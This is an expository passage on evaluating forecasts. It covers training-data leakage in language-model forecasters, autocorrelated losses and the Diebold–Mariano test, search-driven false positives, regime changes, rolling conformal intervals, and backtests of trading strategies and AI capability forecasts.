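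A search engine's ranking can reveal later information even when the pages it returns contain none. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. It returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that date only after the events of January 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. If a company closes, news reports mention it less, so a test built from later news will contain few questions about its future.

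### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to test a pretrained model only on outcomes from after its training data ended. When comparing several models, Meyer and colleagues propose starting the test after the latest date in any model's training data. This protects against direct and indirect leakage, but it leaves the newest models with the shortest test periods. It also relies on the developer's stated cutoff, which outsiders usually cannot verify. If the model can search the web, the analyst also needs copies of pages saved before each origin.

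The period after the cutoff may also be unusually easy or hard to forecast. In the rainfall study, Chronos had a lower loss on data recorded after its release than on older data from the same group of gauges, because the rainfall had changed. For the same reason, a drop in accuracy after the cutoff does not prove that the earlier scores were inflated.

To test earlier periods, researchers can train a separate model for each origin on text from before it. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) trained twelve language models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models rated 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each year's headlines, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the return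 was 0.330 percentage points higher. The 2024 model also did slightly better on general language tests, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

Each of these models took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 processors to train. With 1.3 billion parameters, they are tiny by current standards, so their results cannot show how well a leading model would have forecast the same events. Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. This keeps out later text, but some of the pages were already many years old when they were collected. A model with a 2015 cutoff may therefore have been trained on less information about 2015 than a forecaster had at the time.

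The strongest safeguard is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for time-series foundation models, with more than 5,000 rounds of forecasts on 186 energy series. *Impermanent* (Garza and colleagues, 2026) does the same with forecasts of GitHub activity. Both are real-time prequential tests in Dawid's sense.

Even when a test uses data from after a model's release, researchers could adjust its design to fit the outcomes if those are already known. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, distinguishes this kind of test from a live one. In one of its tests, the outcomes came too late to be in the models' training data, but the researchers made the forecasts after the outcomes were known. The study also keeps a live log, in which a scheduled program issues each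 96-hour forecast a few hours after its midnight origin, while most of those hours are still to come.

Live tests are slow, especially at long horizons, and the existing ones cover few subjects. Researchers can also enter many models and report only the successful ones. Above all, a live test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. A test that starts in 2026 cannot show how a model would have performed in the spring of 2020, and the training data of a model built after that spring may include what happened.

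## How sure can one be of a result from a few origins?

An evaluation from 40 origins gives 40 losses, but their average is usually much less certain than an average of 40 independent measurements, because neighbouring origins share training data and their forecast periods overlap if the horizon is longer than the step. A model that overestimates the trend at one origin will probably overestimate it at the next. With a horizon of four months, forecasts made at the end of January and the end of February both miss any surprise in March, April or May.

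### Effective sample size

In the simplest model of this dependence, losses from neighbouring origins have a correlation of $r$, losses two origins apart have a correlation of $r^2$, and so on. This is first-order autocorrelation. If each loss has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $n$ origins is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+2r+2r^2+2r^3+\dots\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

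An average of $m$ independent losses would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent losses that would be equally informative, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $n=40$ and $r=0.6$, the effective sample size is 10, and the standard error of the average loss is twice what the usual formula gives. Only a longer test period would add much information, because losses from origins closer together are more correlated. If the analyst switches from 40 monthly origins to four a month, there are 160 losses, but the correlation between neighbours rises to about 0.88 and the effective sample size stays at about 10.

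The effective sample size is uncertain too. A correlation of 0.6 estimated from 40 losses has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.35 to 0.85. The effective sample size would be 19 if the correlation were 0.35, and 3 if it were 0.85.

Overlapping horizons produce a different pattern of correlation. If a forecast repeats the last value of a random walk with independent monthly shocks, each four-month error is the sum of four shocks, and errors from neighbouring monthly origins share three of them. The correlations are therefore 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at distances of one, two and three months, and zero beyond that. For estimating the average error, 40 origins again give as much information as 10 independent ones. If the shocks are normally distributed, squared errors are less strongly correlated than the errors themselves, so for estimating the average squared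 error the 40 origins are equivalent to about 14.5 independent ones.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Comparing two models on the same origins is often easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. A difficult month tends to raise both losses, and taking the difference removes much of what they share. Diebold and Mariano built the standard test on these differences in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). If $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the two errors from origin $t$, the difference is $d_t=L(e_{1,t})-L(e_{2,t})$, and the test statistic is

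$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{LR}}/n}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{LR}}=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ origins apart. The sum, called the long-run variance, accounts for the dependence. If the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

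Two models that forecast monthly sales from 40 origins might have MAEs of 10 and 9, with a standard deviation of 2.5 for the differences between their absolute errors. If the differences are treated as independent, the standard error of their mean is 0.40 and the DM statistic is 2.53, so the second model looks significantly better. But if the differences have a first-order autocorrelation of 0.6, their long-run variance is 25 instead of 6.25. The standard error doubles to 0.79, and the DM statistic falls to 1.26. The 95% interval for the true difference then runs from −0.55 to 2.55, so the first model could be slightly better. An average difference of 1 would need about 96 origins, or eight years of monthly forecasts, to be significant.

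The analyst must estimate the long-run variance from the same few differences. Diebold and Mariano used only the covariances up to $h-1$ periods apart, because errors from an optimal forecast $h$ periods ahead should be uncorrelated beyond that. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) showed that with small samples and horizons of several periods, this estimate is often negative, so the statistic cannot be calculated. A common remedy is to give more distant covariances steadily smaller weights, which keeps the estimate from going negative.

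With very few origins, the normal distribution is also a poor approximation to the distribution of DM. In the worked series of eight values, the absolute errors of the expanding mean exceed those of the last-value forecast by 1.5, 0, 0.83 and 2.43. DM is 2.67, above the threshold of 1.96. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that lowers DM to 2.31. They also replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution, which here has three degrees of freedom and a threshold of 3.18. The advantage of repeating the last value is therefore not significant. There are good reasons to expect the expanding mean to do badly on a rising series, but the results from these four origins are only weak evidence that it does.

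No such correction makes the test reliable when the differences are extremely persistent. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) showed in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that stronger dependence first makes real differences in accuracy harder to detect. Past a certain point, the test cannot tell real differences from chance and often rejects equal accuracy when it is true.

Simple benchmarks are especially prone to this problem. Coroneo and Iacone compared an autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target. When inflation stays above 2% for two years, the constant forecast is too low the whole time, so its losses are strongly correlated over time. The test did not reject equal accuracy even at short horizons, where the constant forecast was less accurate. A good forecast's advantage can therefore be harder to show against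 a poor benchmark than against a decent one. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first using a unit-root test to check whether the differences in loss wander without returning to a fixed average.

### Forecasts, models and methods

Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, including survey forecasts whose method nobody can reconstruct. Economists have mostly used it to compare models. Diebold warned against this in 2015, objecting that such comparisons "waste data by splitting samples". A test on the full record usually has more power to detect whether an input belongs in a model.

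In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) agree that tests on later data are weak for that purpose. They defend the tests for judging how well a model forecasts and for finding periods in which it stops working. The disagreement is partly about what is being compared, and later versions of the test differ on this point.

West's 1996 version compares how accurate two models would be if their true coefficients were known. The forecasts use estimated coefficients, so West added terms for estimation error to the long-run variance. Under the formulas in Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, if the test period is as long as the first training period, the variance that comes purely from estimation has a weight of 0.61 with an expanding window, 0.67 with a sliding window and 1 if the model is fitted once. If the test period is a tenth as long, the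 weight is about 0.1 in all three cases. The extra terms disappear when the analyst both fits and scores the models by squared error, as long as neither model is a special case of the other.

Two models are nested when one is a special case of the other. For example, a regression that predicts exchange-rate changes from interest rates becomes a random walk when all its coefficients are zero. If interest rates are useless, the two models with their true coefficients make identical errors at every origin, so the difference and its variance are both zero and the normal approximation does not hold. Clark and McCracken derived the distribution to use instead, which depends on the number of extra inputs and on the relative lengths of the training and test periods. Analysts can take thresholds from published tables in simple cases and simulate them in others.

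Estimating useless coefficients also adds noise to the larger model's forecasts. Clark and West correct for this by reducing that model's mean squared error by the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts. For example, if the mean squared errors are 4.0 for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger one, and the average squared difference is 0.5, the larger model's corrected error is 3.6. The test result may then be legitimate evidence that the extra inputs have predictive power, but it is a poor reason to use the larger model, because its actual forecasts were slightly worse.

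Models that are not nested can have the same problem. If two regressions each have a constant and one useless input of their own, they too make identical errors in theory. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random disturbance to both the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio, so there is no need to check for this beforehand.

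Giacomini and White took a different approach in 2006. Their test compares forecasting methods as people use them, including the errors that come from estimating coefficients on a training window of a given length. Consider a series with mean $\mu$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. One method always predicts zero, and the other predicts the mean of the last $R$ values. Their expected squared errors are

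$$\sigma^2+\mu^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

With $\mu=0.2$ and $\sigma=1$, the methods are equally accurate when $R=25$. With a shorter window, predicting zero is more accurate, even though it is wrong about the mean. The answer to West's question is that the model with a mean is better for any window, because the true mean is not zero. A company choosing a method to run next month needs to know which method is more accurate with its own window.

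The Giacomini–White test works for nested models and many estimation methods, but it requires a sliding window that is short compared with the test period. It does not cover an expanding window, because estimation error would eventually vanish as the training data grew. Clark and McCracken later developed a test for some nested regressions that allows expanding windows.

### Searching for a winner

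All these thresholds assume that the analyst planned one comparison. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

Even a study of only two models allows such a search, because the record can be split in many places. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found little guidance in the literature on where to split it. In published studies, the test period ranges from a twentieth to ten times the length of the training period. Hansen and Timmermann report that picking the most favourable split can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to over 20%.

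In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) simulated series of 200 observations, tried every sliding training window from 30 to 170 observations, and kept the most significant result. This search raised the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the kind of test. With only five windows, the rate was still 12.9% to 14.5%.

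They raise the threshold to account for choosing the best result from a search. For two models that are not nested, and windows between 15% and 85% of the record, DM must exceed 2.75 instead of 1.96. The 2.53 from the comparison of sales models would fall short of this threshold even if the differences were independent.

Rossi and Inoue then examined exchange rates, which Meese and Rogoff's models had failed to forecast better than a random walk. They used monthly data from 1973 to 2008 for ten currencies and compared a random walk with two models, one based on interest rates and the other on inflation and economic output. Incomplete data left 17 combinations of currency and model. With the 120-month window of an earlier study, the model significantly beat the random walk in four of the 17. When they searched all the window lengths and applied the stricter threshold, it did so in 13.

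How well a model appears to predict can therefore depend heavily on the window, and correcting for the search does not always weaken the evidence. The models tended to do better with short windows, possibly because the relations between variables kept changing. A second test in the study, which averaged results over all windows, found predictive ability in only four combinations, so the favourable results did not hold across most windows. The correction also does not account for having tried 17 combinations, as Rossi and Inoue acknowledge.

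A search over inputs is less risky when models are judged on later data than on the training data. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 50 observations that no input could predict and searched through regressions with one to four inputs. When they judged the regressions on the data used to fit them and had 25 candidate inputs, the chance was more than 70% that at least one regression would beat the benchmark by a margin that a single regression would reach only 5% of the time. For four-input regressions judged on fresh data, that chance reached 5% only with 20 candidate inputs, which allow 4,845 different regressions. Overfitting makes forecasts of fresh data worse, so a regression with useless inputs is less likely to beat the benchmark by luck. Clark and West's correction adjusts for this effect and so removes much of the protection it gives.

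Trading rules with few coefficients to estimate lack this handicap, and software can try thousands of them. Traders often judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Over five years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a rule with no skill has a standard error of about 0.45. The best of 100 such independent rules will have a ratio of about 1.1 on average, which would look attractive if it were the only one reported.

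The probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the rule with the best score on one part of the data will score below the median of all the rules on the rest. One can estimate it by dividing the record into ten blocks, picking the best rule on five of them and ranking that rule on the other five, then repeating this for all 252 ways to choose the five blocks. If the chosen rule falls below the median in 120 of them, the estimate is 48%, about what one would expect if no rule had any skill. A rule that is really better than the others would give a figure near zero.

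The calculation needs results for every rule the trader tried, including the abandoned ones. Many of the splits also use later data to pick a rule and earlier data to test it, so the result describes the effect of the search and does not estimate future profit.

### More test cases, little more evidence

A large number of test cases can easily contain only a small amount of evidence. The audit *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) shows this for models that recognise activities such as walking from motion sensors. These models classify rather than forecast, but their tests have the same problem of overlap. Researchers cut each recording into short segments, typically ten seconds long, and the model classifies each one. With 75% overlap, a new ten-second segment starts every 2.5 seconds.

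On two real data sets, that overlap gave almost four times as many test segments but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about the difference between two models. Shi and colleagues also simulated pairs of equally accurate models and counted how often a test showed a significant difference between them at the 5% level. The corrected test uses a long-run variance, as the Diebold–Mariano test does.

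| Overlap between segments | False positives, segments treated as independent | False positives, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

These figures apply to claims about the recordings in the test. In another simulation, which looked at claims about new people, treating segments as independent gave false positives 72.4% of the time. Correcting for dependence over time lowered this only to 66.2%, but averaging each person's results before comparing across people lowered it to 5.5%. Forecasters who pool many series face a similar problem. A retailer that forecasts 10,000 products from four origins has 40,000 errors, but one cold spring could affect thousands of them at once.

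### Reporting the spread

Scores can also vary so much between test periods that their average is not typical of any of them. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026) tested a model that simulates daily returns for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The model's score is the percentage of simulated histories whose distribution of returns does not differ significantly from the real one in a statistical test. In a walk-forward test with six test periods, the median score was 62.1%. The score was below 10% in two of the periods, the COVID crash and the start of the 2022 rise in interest rates, and every other model in the comparison also failed in those two.

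The basic version of the model had scored 78% in a single test on data from January 2024 to April 2026. Alswaidan and colleagues reasonably consider the walk-forward median a better guide to live use than that single score. But the median doesn't reflect how low the worst scores are, and someone using the model for stress testing would care most about the two periods that produced them.

The same study shows that a few test periods can do little to distinguish similar models. Alswaidan and colleagues compared versions with three and six hidden market regimes. The difference in fit to later data was at most 0.07 standard errors, and its sign changed when they used four test periods instead of six. They sensibly chose the smaller model.

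With so few periods, an analyst can avoid the normal approximation by using a sign-flip test. The test assumes that if two methods are equally good, each difference in loss is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst calculates the average difference for every possible combination of signs and sees how often it is at least as large as the one observed. Four differences have only 16 combinations, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%, and four origins on one series can never give a significant result at the 5% level. Six origins can give a p-value of 3.1%, but only if the same method wins every time. The test also treats the differences as independent, so overlapping forecasts would make the p-values too low.

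Testing on several series helps if the series are not too closely related. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, tested a new way of calculating prediction intervals on nine public series with four origins each. They reported paired differences with bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, and an exact sign-flip test. They also reported that their method's intervals were no closer to the intended coverage than those of the simpler method it was based on. Averaging the four origins within each series would leave nine differences and 512 combinations of signs, enough for the sign-flip test to give a clear result if one method were consistently better.

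A forecaster should publish the loss at each origin as well as the average, preferably in a plot against time that includes the benchmark's losses. The plot shows whether a model beats the benchmark steadily or leads only because of two good months. The forecaster should also give an interval for the average difference from the benchmark that allows for dependence, and state the horizon, the step, the training window and the method used to estimate the long-run variance. Shi and colleagues would add the unit to which the claim applies, such as new recordings or new people, and the number of independent units in the test.

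The forecaster should also list every window, split point, input set and performance measure tried, and show how the result changes across them. The choice of measure alone can change the conclusion. On one of the two data sets in the audit, the difference in accuracy between the models was not significant, but one model led by 13 to 18 points on a measure that gives rare activities the same weight as common ones. Readers also need to know how many different regimes the origins cover, because 40 origins in one calm period test the models only in calm conditions.

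## What can past origins show about a change of regime?

Even a test whose origins cover several regimes measures a model only against past changes. Applying its results to the next change requires an assumption about how the process changes, and data from before that change cannot confirm the assumption.

### Identical pasts, different futures

Suppose two processes have produced identical data up to today. In process A the series stays at its present level, and in process B the level jumps tomorrow. A backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past data, produces the same fitted models and the same errors in both cases. More origins or a stricter significance test would not help, because the data that distinguish A from B do not exist yet.

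Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the method's expected losses tomorrow under the two processes, and let $\hat R$ be any estimate calculated from the data so far. Since $\hat R$ is the same number in both cases,

$$\max\big(|\hat R-R_A|,\ |\hat R-R_B|\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,|R_A-R_B|$$

For example, suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the forecast is the mean of the last 20 values. Tomorrow's expected squared error is 1.05 if the level stays the same and 5.05 if it jumps by 2. These errors differ by 4, so any single estimate of the expected squared error will be wrong by at least 2 in one of the two cases.

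Forecasters therefore have to rule out some possible futures by assumption. They often assume slow drift, meaning that the process changes only a little from one period to the next. If so, the errors from the latest origins are a good guide to the next error, and a better one than older errors.

The analyst can also average the losses separately for each kind of regime, then weight each average by how often that kind is expected to occur. For example, a method with an average loss of 1 in calm periods and 4 in turbulent ones should have an average loss of 1.6 if a fifth of future periods are turbulent. This works only if the old kinds of regime return and the analyst can estimate how often.

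A model that switches between regimes also has to recognise the current one in time. An earlier version of Lee's study of share returns reported a regime-dependent link between the value factor (the return on cheap shares relative to expensive ones) and the size factor (the return on small companies relative to large ones). Lee then re-estimated the regimes using only data from before each test block. For 2010–2024, adding the value factor's history made forecasts of the size factor slightly worse on average, with or without regimes in the model. In some of Lee's simulations, adding an informative input made fitted regime models less accurate, because fitting errors can outweigh the benefit of the information.

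The third assumption is that the mechanism is stable, meaning that outcomes keep the same relation to the inputs even if the inputs change. In the earlier example of electricity demand, this assumption failed when households bought air conditioners. Even if it holds, past errors cannot measure a model's accuracy on inputs that have never occurred, such as weather more extreme than any on record.

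### A jump in level

A simple example shows how a sound backtest can lead to the wrong choice. A series varies around a constant level with independent noise of variance 1, and the forecast is the mean of the last $m$ values. Then the level jumps by 2 and stays there. If $k$ of the $m$ values in the window come from after the jump, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

$$1+\frac1m+4\Big(\frac{m-k}{m}\Big)^2$$

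The last term is zero before the jump and again once the window contains only new values.

| Values seen since the jump | Error, $m=20$ | Error, $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 5.05 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

With enough origins before the jump, a rolling-origin evaluation would correctly show that the 20-value window is more accurate than the 5-value window. But five observations after the jump, the 20-value window's expected error is almost three times that of the 5-value window.

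Which window is better in the long run depends on how often such jumps occur. Each jump adds a total of 28.7 to the squared error of the 20-value mean before the old values leave its window, compared with 8.8 for the 5-value mean. In calm periods, the 20-value mean's squared error is lower by 0.15 per forecast. The 5-value mean is therefore better on average if jumps of this size occur more often than about once every 133 periods, or 11 years of monthly data. A ten-year backtest might contain one jump or none. On average, the 5-value mean would have slightly lower error if there were one jump, and the 20-value mean would have lower error if there were none.

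### What past breaks can teach

If the record contains breaks, the analyst can align the losses by time since each break, instead of by calendar date, to see how quickly each method recovers. Recovery is easier to predict than the date of the next break because it depends partly on the method. For example, a mean of the last five values no longer includes the old level five observations after a break, however large the jump was. The same comparison could show whether frequent retraining helps after a break, which Zanotti's stable retail data could not show.

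In 2009 Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test for forecast breakdowns, cases in which a model forecasts significantly worse than its fit to the training data would suggest. For each origin $t$, they calculate a surprise loss:

$$SL_{t+h}=L_{t+h}-\bar L_t$$

Here $L_{t+h}$ is the loss on the new outcome and $\bar L_t$ is the average loss on the training window. A breakdown means that the average surprise loss is significantly above zero, after allowing for autocorrelation.

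In the window example with $m=20$, the expected training loss before the jump is 0.95 and the forecast loss is 1.05. The surprise loss is therefore 0.10 before anything changes, because any fitted model does a little better on its training data. It rises to 4.10 for the first forecast after the jump and falls to 1.60 five observations later. After ten observations it is back to 0.10, although the forecast loss is still almost twice its normal level, because the window now mixes old and new values and the mean fits the training data badly too. A small surprise loss therefore does not prove that a model has recovered.

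Giacomini and Rossi found a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation based on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. They linked the breakdown to the volatility of inflation and to changes in monetary policy. Such links can help predict later breakdowns only if those have similar causes.

From the 1990s onwards, Michael Clements and David Hendry studied which kinds of break do the most damage to economic forecasts. They concluded that the main culprits are location shifts, sudden changes in the mean around which a series varies. A simple autoregressive model shows why:

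$$y_t=\mu+\phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t$$

Let the mean $\mu$ be 100, the coefficient $\phi$ be 0.5 and the noise variance be 1. If the mean rises to 104 and the forecaster keeps the old model, its forecasts average 102 once the series has settled at the new level, because the model still pulls them towards the old mean. Its expected squared error rises from 1 to 5. If $\phi$ falls to 0.3 instead and the mean stays at 100, the error rises only to about 1.04, because the forecasts are still correct on average.

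Repeating the last value gives an expected squared error of 1.33 both before the shift and after the series has settled. It therefore does worse than the model in a backtest without a shift, but much better after a location shift. This may be one reason Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models had such trouble beating a random walk.

Forecasters can also keep the model and add its latest error to the next forecast, a simple form of intercept correction. In this example, the expected squared error becomes 2 in both regimes. The correction increases error when conditions are stable and limits it after a shift, so its value again depends on how often shifts occur.

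### Counting regimes

To estimate how often a model fails after a change of regime, the analyst has to count regimes instead of origins. Suppose the model has worked in all of $n$ regimes, and that these regimes and the next one are independent and comparable. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

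$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 12 regimes, $p_{\max}$ is 22%. It is 78% with two regimes and 95% with one, even if that one regime contains hundreds of origins. Bringing $p_{\max}$ below 5% would take 59 regimes without a failure. A single failure among 12 regimes raises $p_{\max}$ to 34%.

In Alswaidan and colleagues' study of share returns, every model failed in two of the six test periods. If the periods were independent and comparable, a 90% interval for the failure rate would run from about 6% to 73%.

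It is also optimistic to assume that past regimes are independent and comparable. Two financial crises with the same cause are not independent, and a pandemic may not be comparable with anything else in the record. Analysts usually define the regimes after seeing the data, so they can increase the number of regimes by dividing one long episode into several.

Many studies do not report results by regime. Xu and colleagues examined studies of trading systems based on language models and found only four that gave separate results for at least two defined market regimes. Of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Xu and colleagues accept that a claim about one episode does not need evidence from every crisis, but a claim that a system is ready for general use needs broader evidence.

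Breaks also make it harder to show that one method is better than another. Lee simulated comparisons with as many observations as the US part of the study, using a strict test that adjusted for 2,400 comparisons. When one method had a large real advantage, the test detected it in 68% of simulations with independent observations and in none of those where the process changed abruptly.

### Prediction intervals under slow drift

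Rolling-origin errors have the clearest connection to future errors under the assumption of slow drift. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, worked out how well they can set prediction intervals under this assumption. Conformal prediction, like Williams and Goodman's method, uses past errors to set the width of an interval. Its usual guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Time series rarely meet that condition.

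Halkiewicz's version uses only the $m$ most recent absolute errors from a rolling-origin evaluation. For a 90% interval, it finds the value that 90% of those errors do not exceed, then adds that value to the new forecast and subtracts it to get the upper and lower limits.

A forecaster at origin $T$ who predicts $h$ periods ahead can use errors only from origins up to $T-h$. Halkiewicz's formula starts from origin $T-1$, whose outcome is not yet known when $h$ is greater than one.

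Halkiewicz assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually and that errors far apart in time are nearly independent. In the main case, the probability that an error stays below any given size can change by at most $L/T$ from one origin to the next. The difference between the interval's actual coverage and 90% is then at most

$$\frac{\Gamma}{\sqrt m}+L\,\frac mT+\text{approximation error}+\text{model error}$$

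The first term is the noise from estimating the width with only $m$ errors, and $\Gamma$ is larger when the errors are more dependent. The second is the bias from using old errors. The approximation error comes from the mathematics and is small for large $m$, and the model error comes from fitting the forecasting model to limited data. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best $m$ grows as $T^{2/3}$. With the same constants, if the record is eight times as long, the best window is four times as long and the bound on the coverage error halves. Halkiewicz also proved that no method can improve on this rate for every process that meets the assumptions.

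Waiting longer will not always make the intervals better. Keeping $L$ fixed while $T$ grows spreads the same amount of change over more observations. If the process instead drifts by a constant amount $\delta$ per period, then $L=\delta T$, and the best window is $(\Gamma/2\delta)^{2/3}$ whatever the length of the record. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points and $\Gamma$ is 0.5, the lowest value the theory allows, the best window has about 40 errors. The first two terms then add up to about 12 percentage points, and more years of data would not reduce that figure.

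In practice, the intervals can do much better than the bound. Halkiewicz tested them on six real series and 93 series from the M4 competition. Intervals based on recent errors beat those based on the whole history in 86% of comparisons. The median improvement was 12.3% on the Winkler score, which penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them. At short and medium horizons, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of 90%. The best window length grew roughly as the record length to the power 0.61. The 95% interval for that exponent was 0.42 to 0.81, which includes the predicted two-thirds but also many other values.

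The theory does not cover sudden breaks, because its limit on drift applies to the next error as well as the recorded ones. This rules out the kind of jump that separates processes A and B. If a break shifts the probabilities by 10 percentage points between neighbouring origins, the second term for a window of 40 errors exceeds 100%, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation suddenly doubles. An interval based on old errors would cover 59% of outcomes instead of 90%. After 20 new errors, an interval based on the last 100 would still cover only about 68%, because the other 80 date from the calmer period. An interval based on the last 20 would have recovered by then, but its width would vary more by chance in stable conditions.

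### Marketed backtests and live results

Banks and asset managers sell rule-based trading strategies to pension funds and other large investors. Because a new strategy has no real trading history, the seller provides a backtest, which shows how the rules would have performed in the past. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compares backtests with performance after launch for 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025. The average backtest covered 13.7 years and the average live record 5.6 years. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data. According to Liu's disclosure, the firm had no financial interest in the strategies and no part in the analysis.

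Liu scaled all returns to the same volatility. The strategies earned an average of 4.1% a year above the risk-free rate in the last 12 months of the backtests, and 1.0% in their first 12 live months. Returns fell most for commodity strategies, from 6.5% to 2.1%, and did not fall significantly for strategies based on interest rates. The live figures exclude trading costs, so investors would have earned less.

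Part of the fall could reflect unusually good years followed by ordinary ones. Liu found that the fall was larger than this effect alone would produce, and that sellers had not timed launches to each strategy's own best months. The conditions shared by similar strategies mattered more. Liu sorted the strategies into seven types, such as momentum strategies, which buy assets that have recently risen. Strategies launched after an exceptionally good year for their type lost over four percentage points more than those launched after an exceptionally bad one.

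Liu compared each strategy's return with the average of the others of its type to separate skill from shared conditions. Backtests seemed to predict live returns, but the relation almost disappeared once Liu measured them against the peer average. In the first year, 59% of strategies did worse than their peers, and the median strategy in the full sample trailed its peers by 0.8 percentage points.

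Suppose momentum strategies earn 2% a year in the long run but earned 7% last year, and a new momentum strategy shows an 8% return in a backtest of that year. Most of the 8% comes from a good year for momentum, and based on Liu's evidence, the remaining percentage point probably wouldn't last either. Liu advises investors to compare a backtest with similar strategies and to discount it more heavily after an exceptional run.

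Liu's study can't show exactly how much of the fall came from a change of regime. The sellers designed the rules with knowledge of the backtest period and launched only the strategies they liked, so some of the apparent skill may have been overfitting. The sample is also less varied than the number of strategies suggests, because the strategies fall into 104 combinations of type and launch year, and even those share many market events.

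### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress face the same problem with far less data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. It divides 38 language models into four groups by release date and tests each method on the last three groups, using an expanding window with three origins.

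Some methods predicted scores directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a single score summarising several benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the RMSE was 0.125 for release date alone, 0.095 for release date with Elo and 0.082 for release date with the summary score. Pimpale and colleagues chose the version with Elo for their real forecasts because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models.

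They then applied it to AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. For January 2026, they forecast a success rate of 54% for agents with a simple setup and 87% for those with the best available setup.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest published scores at the time. The forecast for the best setup was therefore about six points too high, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. The forecast for simple setups was about 20 points too low, since the same model solved about 74% of the problems on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal agent. This second comparison is approximate because that agent differed from the one Pimpale and colleagues used.

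Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen. Almost all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They noted that progress might be faster than forecast because OpenAI's o1 had just introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. They also noted that some of their test periods lasted only two months. The backtest therefore contained little evidence about forecasts made almost a year ahead, and hardly any about the new kind of model.

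Later data support the warning. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But this kind of test can detect a faster trend only after some of the faster progress has happened.

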